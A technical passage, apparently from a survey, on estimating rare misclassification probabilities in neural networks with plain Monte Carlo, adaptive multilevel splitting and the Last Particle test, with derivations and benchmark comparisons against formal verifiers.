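Thresholds that plain sampling can reach are still informative about worst-case robustness. Baluta and colleagues compared the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO returned "Yes" with θ = η = 10⁻³ to the smallest at which projected gradient descent fooled the network. The correlation between the two sizes, computed over 25 images per network, averaged 0.86 across networks but was 0.58 for Inception-v3. The roughly flat boundaries that Franceschi and colleagues studied would produce this pattern, because the failure rate near such a boundary can be calculated from the distance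 to it, and vice versa.

### Where plain sampling is enough

Plain Monte Carlo is usually the right choice for rates above roughly one in ten thousand, where an estimate with 10% error takes at most a million calls, or 50 minutes at the ImageNet speed above. This threshold depends on how long each call takes, and is several powers of ten lower for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu.

Most sampling-based robustness measures published in 2025 and 2026 deal with probabilities large enough for plain random sampling to be practical. The three examples here all stay well above one in a million. *BaB-prob* (2025), a verifier that uses Monte Carlo to approximate the probabilities in its calculation, checks by default whether the network keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95, so it allows a p of up to 5%. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*,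 Levene and Harris (2026) estimate a level that the network's mean squared error over a data set stays below in 95% of noise draws. This level describes typical noise and does not limit the probability of a rare misclassification. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) considers a smaller probability. In one example with a 784-input network, the method it examines uses 200,000 draws to calibrate a set meant to contain the outputs for all but one in ten thousand random inputs.

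Plain sampling also works well for estimating an average failure rate over many inputs, because the draws from every input contribute to the estimate. With M draws on each of D images and an average rate p̄, the relative standard error of the average is at most about 1/√(DMp̄). PRBench used 100 draws per image, which gave about 950,000 draws over the 9,485 CIFAR-10 test images that a conventionally trained ResNet-18 classified correctly. The average failure rate at a radius of 0.03 was 2.36%, with a standard error from sampling of less than 1% of that figure.

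If none of an image's 100 draws fails, that only shows that its failure rate p is below 3%. This affects another of the benchmark's measures, the share of images with a failure rate of at most 1%. An image passes if no more than one of its 100 draws fails, so an image with a true rate of 2% passes 40% of the time.

Plain sampling remains useful as a check on more complicated methods. The expected value of p̂ is p for every N, whatever the shape of the failure region, so a disagreement too large to be sampling noise points to a fault in the other method. Webb and colleagues used 10 billion plain draws as a baseline. Wang and colleagues compared plain sampling on MNIST with a tuned version of subset simulation, the form of splitting used in reliability engineering, and found that the tuned version systematically overestimated the failure rate.

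The number of observed failures limits how precise this check can be. In the same paper's experiments on attempts to make language models break their rules, the new estimator differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. But the reference probabilities had error margins averaging ±27.9%, so the comparison can't establish that the estimator is accurate to within 3%.

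## Splitting a rare event into levels

Plain sampling records only whether each input fails. Multilevel splitting also uses a score for how close each input came to failing. At each stage, it keeps the inputs that came closest, searches near them for inputs that come closer still, and records how much probability it discards.

### The product formula

Choose a rising series of levels −∞ = L_0 < L_1 < … < L_K = 0 for the score. An input whose score reaches zero has also passed every lower level, so

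p = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Each factor is the fraction of inputs above one level that are also above the next. The formula is exact for any choice of levels, and with enough levels no factor is small.

For p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, plain sampling needs 333 million draws for a 10% error. If one could draw inputs directly from the part of the region above any given level, a single intermediate level that splits p into two equal factors of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ would reduce the total to 730,000 draws. Splitting p into seven equal factors of 0.117 would reduce it to 37,000.

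These figures come from adding up the errors of the separate factors. If N independent draws estimate each factor P_k, the relative variance (the square of the relative standard error) of the product is approximately

Σ (1 − P_k) / (N P_k).

For a fixed number of levels, the sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. It also shrinks as the number of levels grows. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016), which uses splitting to fit statistical models, points out that plain Monte Carlo is the special case with one level.

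Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, name two practical difficulties. The user has to sample above a level to estimate each conditional probability efficiently, and doesn't know in advance which levels would make these probabilities equal.

### Where the method came from

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, in a paper on estimating how many particles pass through a material. When a simulated particle gets far enough into the material, the simulation replaces it with several copies, which then separate because each follows its own random path. Copies of a perturbed image would stay identical, because the image has no random path left to follow.

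Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001) deals with this by moving each copy at random while keeping it above the current level. Cérou and Guyader list several other groups that proposed variants of the same idea. According to the introductory paper *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), subset simulation doesn't depend on the inner properties of the system, so it could be useful in many fields.

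Setting each level from the scores of the current sample solves the second difficulty. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, trace this method to the 2000s, when it appeared as adaptive multilevel splitting, subset simulation and nested sampling. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) analysed the version that replaces one particle at a time, now known as Last Particle. Cérou, del Moral and colleagues (2012), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*, applied adaptive levels to watermarking and fingerprinting digital content. Teddy Furon, a co-author of that paper, later worked with Tit and Rousset on neural networks.

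Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks after Sebastian Nowozin suggested it. They cite Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber as their source, but their algorithm discards most particles at every level, which makes it closer to subset simulation.

### The algorithm

Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMLS), as Webb and colleagues use it, has four settings: the number of particles N, the fraction ρ of particles that survives each level, the number of moves M, and a floor P_min.

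1. Draw N inputs from the input model. These are the particles. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Score the particles and sort them. Set the level L to the score of the particle ranked ρN from the top, or to zero if that score is above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles whose score is at least L. Unless some scores tie, this share is ρ at every level before the last.
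4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and report zero. If L is zero, stop and report the running estimate.
5. Discard every particle below L. Draw N particles from the survivors at random, with replacement. With ρ = 0.1, each survivor gets ten copies on average.
6. Move each particle M times without letting it fall below L, then return to step 2.

The survivors in step 5 already have the right distribution. If particles follow the input model restricted to scores above the old level, those scoring above the new level follow the input model restricted to scores above the new level. But there are too few distinct points, so the moves in step 6 spread the copies out again.

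Each move is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. From the current input x, propose a nearby input x′ by adding a random change that is equally likely in either direction. If x′ scores below L, reject it and leave the particle at x. Otherwise accept it with probability

min( 1, π(x′) / π(x) ).

For a uniform input model, the sampler accepts every proposal that stays inside the region and scores at least L. Moves between any two such inputs are equally frequent in both directions, so they leave the restricted distribution unchanged.

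Tiny steps are almost always accepted but leave the particle close to its starting point, while large steps mostly land below the level and are rejected. Webb and colleagues therefore adjust the step size to aim for an acceptance rate of 23.4%, a common theoretical target for random-walk moves in high dimension. After each round of M moves, they halve the step size of any particle with a lower rate and multiply the others by 1.02. They also move every particle, even though one copy of each survivor could have stayed where it was, to limit the build-up of correlation from level to level.

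### A run at p = 3 × 10⁻⁷

For the flat-boundary classifier with score u·x − τ and standard Gaussian inputs, the levels follow from the normal distribution, so we can calculate what a run should look like. A threshold of τ = 4.99 gives p = 3 × 10⁻⁷. With ρ = 0.1, perfect sampling and very many particles, a run would go as follows.

| Level | Score threshold | Share of particles at or above it | Running estimate |
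|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.71 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −2.66 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −1.90 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −1.27 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.73 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | −0.24 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The levels get closer together because the tail of the normal distribution falls off faster further out. The user doesn't need to know this, since the particles' scores set the spacing.

After level 6, 30% of the moved particles score zero or more, which means they are failures. This is more than the top tenth used to set each level, so the algorithm sets the last level to zero and counts the whole 30%. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. The last factor always lies between ρ and 1, because the algorithm stops as soon as at least a fraction ρ of the particles fail. Webb and colleagues state that it is less than ρ, which appears to reverse the inequality. Cérou and Guyader give the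 range as greater than ρ and at most 1.

### Calls and error

The first draw takes N calls, and each round of moves takes up to N × M more, since a proposal outside the region needs no call. Webb and colleagues also run a round of moves after the last level, which turns the final particles into a varied set of N misclassified inputs. The total is therefore about N × M × K. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each level takes 10 million calls and the seven-level run takes 70 million. A graphics card can process the N particles in parallel if they fit in memory, but the moves and the levels have to run one after another.

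If every round of moves produced perfect, independent draws, the relative variance of the estimate would be about

K(1 − ρ) / (ρN).

This counts the last factor as if it were ρ. Using its true value of 0.3, the example gives (6 × 9 + 0.7/0.3) / N = 56.3/N, so 10,000 particles give a relative error of 7.5%. (Cérou and Guyader print a version of this formula with one full level too few, but their general variance expression gives all six.)

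A larger ρ discards fewer particles at each level, so it requires more levels. The next table shows this effect for p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and M = 1,000, calculated from the same formula at the three values of ρ that Webb and colleagues tried.

| ρ | Levels | Relative error with N = 10,000 | Calls for that run | Calls for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.5% | 70 million | 39 million |
| 0.25 | 11 | 5.7% | 110 million | 35 million |
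| 0.5 | 22 | 4.6% | 220 million | 47 million |

A higher ρ makes a run more accurate but requires more levels, which offset most of the benefit. As ρ approaches 1, the relative variance falls towards ln(1/p)/N, the limit that Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela proved for runs that replace a fixed number of particles at each step. For p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 particles, that limit corresponds to a relative error of 3.9%.

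Perfect sampling would need about 39,000 draws for a 10% error at ρ = 0.1. The other factor of a thousand in the table is M, the number of calls used to turn each copy into a nearly independent particle. For a relative error e, splitting takes roughly M K² (1 − ρ) / (ρe²) calls, while plain sampling takes 1/(pe²). With ρ = 0.1, the two are equal at a p of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for M = 1,000 and about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for M = 100. Plain sampling needs fewer calls above these values, even under assumptions that favour splitting.

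Below those probabilities, splitting's advantage grows quickly. It uses about eight times fewer calls than plain sampling at p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, and about 770,000 times fewer at 10⁻¹². For an ImageNet classifier at 3 milliseconds per call, estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² would take 9,500 years with plain sampling and four and a half days with splitting.

### When there may be nothing to find

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber's version of the algorithm stops when enough particles reach a score of zero. If the network has no failures in the region, it never stops. For example, if the highest score there is −0.5, the levels keep rising towards −0.5 forever, and every new level divides the running estimate by ten.

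Webb and colleagues added the floor P_min to end such runs. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, any later estimate would also be below it. At ρ = 0.1, reaching their floor of exp(−250) takes 109 levels, or about 1.1 billion calls with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. A user who only cares whether p is below 10⁻⁹ can set P_min to that value and stop after ten levels.

A positive estimate proves more than a zero does. It comes with at least ρN misclassified inputs, and checking any one of them takes a single call to the classifier and proves that the property fails somewhere. A zero means only that this run's estimate fell below the floor, P_min. If the particles gathered in a part of the region with no failures, the run would return zero whatever the value of p. P_min is also not a confidence bound like the one that plain sampling gives after a run with no failures.

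### What the proofs assume

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate's expected value is exactly p, regardless of how many particles there are or how many each step replaces. The proof mainly assumes that the score has a continuous distribution below the target, which rules out ties, and that each replacement particle is an exact, independent draw from the input model restricted to scores above the current level.

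The first assumption is mild for a network with real-valued logits, although a score that is constant over part of the region would violate it. The second doesn't hold for AMLS on a network. Bréhier and colleagues call this "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint", because Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce a bias and correlations that disappear only as the number of moves goes to infinity. They also announced a proof of unbiasedness in a much more general setting, and *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* followed in 2015. Their results on variance and the amount of computation still require perfect sampling.

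The theorem doesn't quite cover the algorithm of Webb and colleagues, which keeps the particle whose score sets the level and counts it as a survivor. Bréhier and colleagues discard that particle. Even under perfect sampling, keeping it makes the estimate too high by a factor of about 1 + 1/(ρN) for each full level. With 10,000 particles and six full levels, the bias is 0.6%, far below the 7.5% random error. *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems* (2024) also reports that adaptive levels cause a positive bias that becomes negligible next to the random error as N grows. With 300 particles, however, the bias is about 3% per level, and averaging repeated runs doesn't remove it.

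Cérou and Guyader allow for imperfect moves, such as Metropolis–Hastings steps. They keep ρ fixed, let N grow, and prove that the estimate converges to p with approximately normal errors, provided that the score and the moves meet certain smoothness conditions. In this limit, setting the levels from the particles gives the same variance as using fixed levels in the best possible positions. The only additional work is sorting the scores.

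The variance formula contains the idealised terms plus extra terms that depend on how well the moves mix. These extra terms measure how strongly a particle's position at one level predicts whether its descendants will reach a failure. They vanish if each round of moves makes the particles' positions independent of where they started. If a few particles sit near the failures and the rest cannot reach them, the extra terms can far exceed the idealised ones, and the result depends on how many particles near the failures the first draw happened to include. The theorem guarantees that enough particles will overcome this, but it does not give the number needed for a particular network.

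### Tests on networks small enough to verify

Webb and colleagues first tested AMLS on CollisionDetection, the car-collision benchmark, whose network has six inputs. A formal verifier finds violations of 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties. They ran AMLS with a uniform input model, ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, and compared the results with those from 10 billion plain draws per property.

AMLS found violations of all 172 properties that had any, while plain sampling missed eight of the rarest. Both methods reported zero for the other 328, but they could not have failed this part of the test, because those properties have no violations and neither method can return a positive estimate without finding one.

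A typical AMLS run took about 3 seconds, against about 3 minutes for plain sampling. This comparison overstates the advantage of AMLS on the more common violations. For p = 10⁻³, 10 billion plain draws give an error of 0.03%, while the idealised error of the AMLS run is about 5%. Plain sampling could match that with 370,000 draws, far fewer than the 30 million calls that AMLS makes. The eight properties that plain sampling missed offer a fairer comparison. For each of them, 10 billion draws produced no failures, which suggests that p is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, an AMLS run takes about 100 million calls and has an idealised error of 9.5%. Plain sampling would need more than a trillion draws to match it.

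The AMLS and plain sampling estimates agreed closely for the properties that plain sampling could measure well, and 30 repeated AMLS runs varied so little that the error bars were barely visible. For the eight properties with the rarest violations, the verifier confirms that violations exist, but there is no independent value of p to compare with the AMLS estimates.

### The effects of ρ, N and M

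Webb and colleagues then varied ρ (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5), N (1,000 to 100,000) and M (100, 250 and 1,000) on the same benchmark. For properties with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, they compared the average AMLS estimate with the plain-sampling estimate.

N made no visible difference to these averages. It mainly controls the random error, and averaging over runs removes most of that error. At p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and N = 1,000, the idealised error is 24% for a single run but only about 4% for the average of 30 runs. A user who can do only one run still needs a large N.

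A higher ρ made the estimates worse for the rarer violations, although in theory it reduces the variance. The error was a bias, which the idealised theory leaves out. The moves were probably the cause, because increasing their number, M, made little difference at ρ = 0.1 but improved the results considerably at 0.25 and 0.5. The rule for adjusting the step size may have contributed. It takes 35 increases of 2% to undo one halving, and a run adjusts the step size only once per level, so the steps can shrink but hardly grow back. A higher ρ means more levels, which give the steps more chances to shrink. Webb and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They settled on ρ = 0.1, which was also the fastest of the three values.

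### Tests on images

The image tests used boxes of various sizes ε around test images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues ran AMLS on ten images from each dataset, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they used a DenseNet, a much deeper classifier with about 2 million parameters. All these runs used ρ = 0.1.

| Dataset | Input values | N | Largest M | Plain draws for comparison | Time for plain sampling | Time for AMLS |
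|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 billion | About 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 billion | About 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 300 | 2,000 | 5 million | About an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

On all three datasets, the AMLS estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever ε was large enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates fell smoothly as ε shrank. A given failure rate occurred at a smaller ε on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

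The number of moves, M, mattered much more here than on the six-input network. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more moves for comparable results, and the rarest events needed the most moves on every dataset. Webb and colleagues suggest using the network's gradient to guide the moves so that fewer are needed.

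Plain sampling could check only part of each curve. Five billion draws estimate p with a 10% error down to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the 5 million draws on the DenseNet do so only down to 2 × 10⁻⁵. For rarer failures, the evidence is that the estimates stabilized as M increased and that repeated runs agreed. Both are good signs, but all the runs used the same kind of random walk from the same input model. If one run can't reach a small, isolated group of failures, the others probably can't either, and they would agree on an estimate that is too low.

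The small error bars also make the DenseNet runs look more precise than they were. Webb and colleagues used 300 particles, the largest batch that fitted in memory, which leaves 30 survivors at each level. Even with perfect moves, a single run at p = 10⁻⁴ would have a relative error of about 35%. An estimate 35% too high is off by only 0.13 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so it would look almost identical to the true value on a plot that spans many powers of ten. Processing the particles in several batches would allow a larger N, but the running time would grow in proportion.

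## Replacing one particle at a time, and testing against a threshold

The splitting algorithm of Webb and colleagues discards nine in ten particles at every level. The Last Particle version discards only the one with the lowest score. *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) analysed this version. If sampling is perfect, the number of replacements in a run follows a simple, exactly known distribution, even with two particles. In 2021, Tit and colleagues used this distribution to build a test of whether p is below a chosen threshold.

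### The algorithm

Last Particle has two main settings: the number of particles N, which must be at least 2, and the number of moves M.

1. Draw N inputs from the input model and score them. Set the step count K to zero.
2. Find the lowest score, L. If L is zero or more, the network misclassifies every particle, so stop and report (1 − 1/N)^K.
3. Otherwise, delete the particle with score L and replace it with a copy of one of the others, chosen at random.
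4. Move the copy M times, rejecting any move that would bring its score down to L or below. Add 1 to K and return to step 2.

The other N − 1 particles don't move, since they already score above L. Each step removes one of the N particles, so it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, and it takes M calls.

The moves take place in Gaussian space. From a particle x, the algorithm proposes

x′ = (x + a·w) / √(1 + a²),

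where w is a new standard Gaussian vector and a is the strength of the move. Adding a·w raises the variance of each coordinate to 1 + a², and the division brings it back to 1. The move therefore leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, and the only remaining check is whether the new score exceeds L. Tit and colleagues adjust a during the run to keep the rejection rate roughly constant, much as Webb and colleagues adjust their step size.

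### Why the number of steps is Poisson

Define the depth of a score ℓ as

Λ(ℓ) = −log P( s(X) ≥ ℓ ),

using the natural logarithm. Depth measures how rare it is to score ℓ or more. It is close to zero for the lowest scores and equals −log p at a score of zero, where failures begin. For p = 10⁻³⁰, failures begin at a depth of 69.1.

If the score has a continuous distribution, a random input lies deeper than b with probability e^(−b), so its depth is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so if an input is known to lie deeper than b, the excess of its depth over b is also exponential with mean 1. The smallest of N independent excesses is exponential with mean 1/N.

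With perfect sampling, each step therefore increases the depth of the lowest particle by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. Events separated by such gaps form a Poisson process, so K, the number of steps before the lowest particle reaches a depth of −log p, has a Poisson distribution with mean

λ = −N log p.

The input dimension and the shape of the failure region don't appear in this result. Only p and N affect the distribution of K.

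### The error of the estimate

For a Poisson variable K with mean λ, the expected value of z^K is e^(λ(z − 1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N gives

E[p̂] = e^(−λ/N) = p,

so the estimate is unbiased for any N. Setting z = (1 − 1/N)² gives the expected value of p̂², and from it the relative variance:

Var(p̂)/p² = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −log p / N.

The approximation requires N to be much larger than −log p. For p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 100 particles, −log p is 15.0, and the relative error is 40% by the exact formula and 39% by the approximate one.

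A 10% error at this p requires about 1,500 particles and 23,000 replacements. At 1,000 moves per replacement, this requires 23 million calls, compared with 39 million for AMLS with ρ = 0.1. Guyader and colleagues call their method only "a bit more efficient" than splitting that discards a fixed share of particles.

They tested both methods on a detector for hidden marks in digital files. Its false-alarm probability has a known formula, which gave 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ in their example. With M = 20 and 100 runs at each N, the spread of the Last Particle estimates matched the theory for as few as 10 particles. The version that kept three quarters of its particles at each level matched its own theory only from about 500 particles. In the limit of large N, the two relative errors are 4.88/√N for Last Particle and 5.25/√N for the other version. (The paper prints 1.58 and 1.66, which are the natural logarithms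 of these figures.)

The distribution of K also gives a confidence interval. For large N, the 95% interval runs from p̂ divided by a factor to p̂ multiplied by the same factor,

exp( 2√(−log p̂ / N) ).

With 100 particles and an estimate of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, the factor is 2.7.

### From a count to a decision

To test p against a threshold p_c, a user can stop the run early. The run is likely to take many steps when p is small, so the test sets a limit m and certifies the network if the lowest score is still negative at the m-th check. If every particle reaches a failure before then, the network is not certified.

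With perfect sampling, N times the depth at the m-th check is the sum of m independent exponential variables with mean 1. This sum has a Gamma distribution with shape m, and the network earns a certificate when the sum is below −N log p. Hence

P(certify) = P(K ≥ m) = (1/(m − 1)!) ∫ t^(m−1) e^(−t) dt, with t running from 0 to −N log p.

A larger p lowers the upper limit of the integral, which makes a certificate less likely. Among networks with p at or above the threshold p_c, a false certificate is therefore most likely when p = p_c. The test uses the smallest m that keeps this probability at or below α.

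Tit and colleagues print t^m in their integrals where the derivation gives t^(m−1). The printed exponent corresponds to a sum of m + 1 exponential variables instead of m. This error didn't affect their published values of m. For example, when N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, −N log p_c is 138.2, and the correct formula gives a false-certificate probability of 1.16% for m = 166 and 0.94% for m = 167. The smallest acceptable value is therefore 167, which matches their table. The printed exponent would give 166.

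Because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_c, lowering the threshold from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ raises m from 64 to 167. A test based on plain sampling would need 10²⁰ times as many draws. A run also ends early when failures are common. At p = 0.001 and N = 2, it reaches a failure after 14 replacements on average.

Using more particles makes the test better at distinguishing failure probabilities above the threshold from those below it, but takes more computation. The table shows the probability that the test issues a certificate, calculated from the Gamma formula for the same threshold and α.

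| True p | N = 2, m = 167 | N = 20, m = 1,470 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁸ | 0.07% | Below 0.001% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | Just under 1% | Just under 1% |
| 10⁻³² | 6% | 54% |
| 10⁻³⁵ | 33% | Above 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 91% | Almost 100% |

With two particles, the test fails to certify a network with p = 10⁻³⁵ two thirds of the time, even though this p is 100,000 times smaller than the threshold. With twenty particles, it nearly always certifies such a network, but the maximum computation is nine times as large.

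### What two particles cost in accuracy

Two particles give a usable test but a very poor estimate. At p = 10⁻³⁰, the number of steps K has a mean of 138 and a standard deviation of 11.8. Each step halves the estimate, lowering it by 0.30 orders of magnitude, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The median run also underestimates the probability by more than eleven orders of magnitude. It takes 138 steps and gives an estimate of 2⁻¹³⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴². The average is still correct, but only because of enormous overestimates in fewer than one run in a billion. In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues describe the tendency to underestimate rare-event probabilities as well known, and attribute it to this kind of heavy upper tail. Reporting e^(−K/N) would centre the logarithm of the estimate on the right value, but the standard deviation would still be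 2.6 orders of magnitude. The test avoids the problem because it uses the distribution of K directly.

Tit and colleagues base their claim that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer classifier calls than AMLS on a single step of each method. By their account, a typical AMLS run moves about 1,000 particles 1,000 times each at every level, while Last Particle moves one particle about 50 times, a ratio of 20,000. But AMLS takes fewer steps. With ρ = 0.1 it reaches 10⁻³⁰ in 30 levels, or 30 million calls. The two-particle test takes at most about 8,400 calls, so the ratio for a whole run is about 3,600.

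The AMLS run is also far more accurate, with an idealised relative error of 52%. To match that, Last Particle would need about 290 particles and 20,000 replacements. AMLS moves 30,000 particles over its 30 levels, so with the same number of moves per particle, Last Particle would make only a third fewer moves in total. It would save a further factor of 20 by using 50 moves per particle where AMLS uses 1,000, but AMLS could cut its moves too if 50 were enough. Only a user who wants a yes or no, and can accept frequent refusals just below the threshold, gets the large saving.

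Last Particle is also hard to run in parallel, since each replacement depends on the one before. In the comparison above, its 20,000 replacements with 50 moves each require a million calls one after another. AMLS needs 30,000 batches of 1,000 calls, which may well take less time on a graphics card. Tit and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many images at once. Replacing several particles per step is another option. Bréhier and colleagues found that replacing one at a time is best for variance and total computation when N is large, but replacing several can be only slightly worse. For example, replacing 10 of 1,000 particles at each step raises the relative variance by only about half a percent.

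### Complete but not sound

Soundness and completeness are the two standard requirements for a certification method in formal verification. A sound method never certifies a network that violates the property, and a complete one always certifies a network that satisfies it. Here the property is that the region contains no misclassified input.

Tit and colleagues describe their test as complete but not sound. It is complete because, if the region contains no failures, no particle can become one, so the run always reaches m steps and ends in a certificate, even if the moves mix badly. When the test refuses to certify, it produces misclassified inputs, as AMLS does when its estimate is positive. These inputs prove that p is positive, but not that it is above the threshold.

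The test isn't sound, because it is designed to allow very rare failures. With two particles and the settings above, it would certify a network with p = 10⁻⁴⁰ in 91% of runs.

The limit α applies to networks whose p is at or above p_c: the test wrongly certifies at most a share α of them. It doesn't follow that a certified network has a p below p_c with probability 1 − α, because that also depends on how common such networks are. Tit and colleagues give a related bound. If a share q of the cases tested have a p above zero but below p_c, the probability that a random case has failures and still receives a certificate is at most

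α + (1 − α)q.

Lowering p_c reduces q, but nobody knows q for a realistic collection of networks.

### When the moves mix imperfectly

The limit α assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from the inputs scoring above L. Tit and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-asymptotic in the sample size. Under perfect sampling, the guarantees hold even for N = 2, but with real moves they hold only in the limit of large M. Tit and colleagues prove that the error shrinks exponentially as M grows, as long as the density of the proposed moves never falls below a certain minimum.

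The rate in the proof depends on the chance that a move acts like a fresh draw from the input model and also lands above the current level. Near a threshold of 10⁻³⁰, that chance is around 10⁻³⁰ or less, so the proof gives no useful bound for 50 moves. The researchers acknowledge that the rate is too pessimistic for practice and leave a better one to future work.

Few moves are enough on an easy problem. The researchers ran the test 1,000 times per setting on a classifier with a flat boundary, with p exactly at the threshold and α = 5%. With two particles and 25 to 200 moves, the test gave false certificates in 2.6 to 4.1% of runs. Guyader and colleagues also had excellent results with 20 moves on their detector, but they call it an extremely regular case and expect worse results in others.

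On a harder problem, poor mixing can push the rate of false certificates far above α, because K increases by one at each step whether or not the particles make progress. If every proposed move fails, the copy stays identical to the original, but the run still gets closer to a certificate. The same happens if the particles climb towards a local maximum just below zero.

Suppose the region has two parts, and the moves can't cross between them. One part holds 1% of random inputs and contains all the failures, while scores in the other never reach zero. With two particles, both start in the part without failures 98% of the time (0.99²), and every such run ends in a certificate, even if p is 10⁻⁶ and the threshold is 10⁻³⁰. Ten repeated runs would all certify the network about 82% of the time, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the certificate is right.

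A larger N makes it more likely that some particle starts in the right part. With two particles, the first replacement deletes one and copies the other, so every later particle descends from a single initial draw.

### Aircraft networks and the ERAN verifier

Tit and colleagues used N = 2, M = 40 and a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰ for their 225 ACAS Xu cases (45 networks with five properties each). They compared the results with ERAN's in a complete mode that combines approximate bounds with an exact optimisation solver. The time limit for ERAN was 600 seconds per case.

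| Last Particle | ERAN certified | ERAN refused | ERAN gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Refused | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Last Particle certified all 107 cases that ERAN had certified, as a complete method must. It also certified 9 of the 112 cases (8%) that ERAN had refused. ERAN left six cases open, one because it ran out of time and five because its solver reported an infeasible problem. Last Particle refused four of these after finding misclassified inputs, which prove that the classifier isn't robust in those cases. The two that it certified remain open because its certificate can't rule out a failure.

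Tit and colleagues attribute the nine false certificates to a threshold that wasn't low enough, which would mean that p is below 10⁻⁵⁰ in those cases. The network has five inputs, and a box filling 10⁻⁵⁰ of a five-dimensional region has sides 10⁻¹⁰ times as long as the region's. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, can't normally distinguish inputs that close together. Particles stuck away from the failures seem a more likely explanation for at least some of the nine. Stuck particles could also explain why all ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

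Last Particle was faster than ERAN on average for four of the five properties, all except property 4. However, the comparison dates from 2021. Developers of verifiers now compete on shared benchmarks and standard hardware, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, so ERAN's running times in that comparison are a poor guide to how long a current tool would take.

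### Handwritten digits and DeepPoly

On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier. DeepPoly computes bounds on each neuron's output over the whole region. If these bounds keep the score below zero, no failure exists. The bounds are often too loose to prove this, so DeepPoly also fails to certify many inputs that have no failures around them.

The comparison covered four networks and uniform noise of up to ε per pixel. Last Particle used N = 2, M = 40 and a threshold of 10⁻³⁵.

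| ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by Last Particle | Time for DeepPoly | Time for Last Particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.69 s | 1.04 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.92 s | 1.03 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.13 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.84 s | 0.96 s |

DeepPoly certifies only images with no failures in their regions, while Last Particle certifies all of those images and some that do have failures. The true share of images without failures is therefore between 82% and 99% at ε = 0.015, and between 22% and 85% at ε = 0.1. The results don't show how much of that gap comes from DeepPoly's loose limits and how much from failures that Last Particle tolerated or missed.

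As ε grows, Last Particle gets slightly faster because it finds more failures and stops early, while DeepPoly slows down. The running times partly reflect the hardware, since Last Particle processed 100 images in parallel on a graphics card.

The 40 moves that Tit and colleagues used may also be too few. Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 for their AMLS estimates on MNIST. The two groups used different kinds of moves, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Tit and colleagues had no independent values of p to show that 40 was enough.

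### ImageNet

The largest test used two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet50, with 100 correctly classified images for each. Tit and colleagues set N = 2, M = 20 and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵.

| Network | ε | Average calls per image | Average time per image | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 20.8 s | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 1,274 | 18.7 s | 64% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 14.5 s | 50% |
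| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 33.9 s | 81% |
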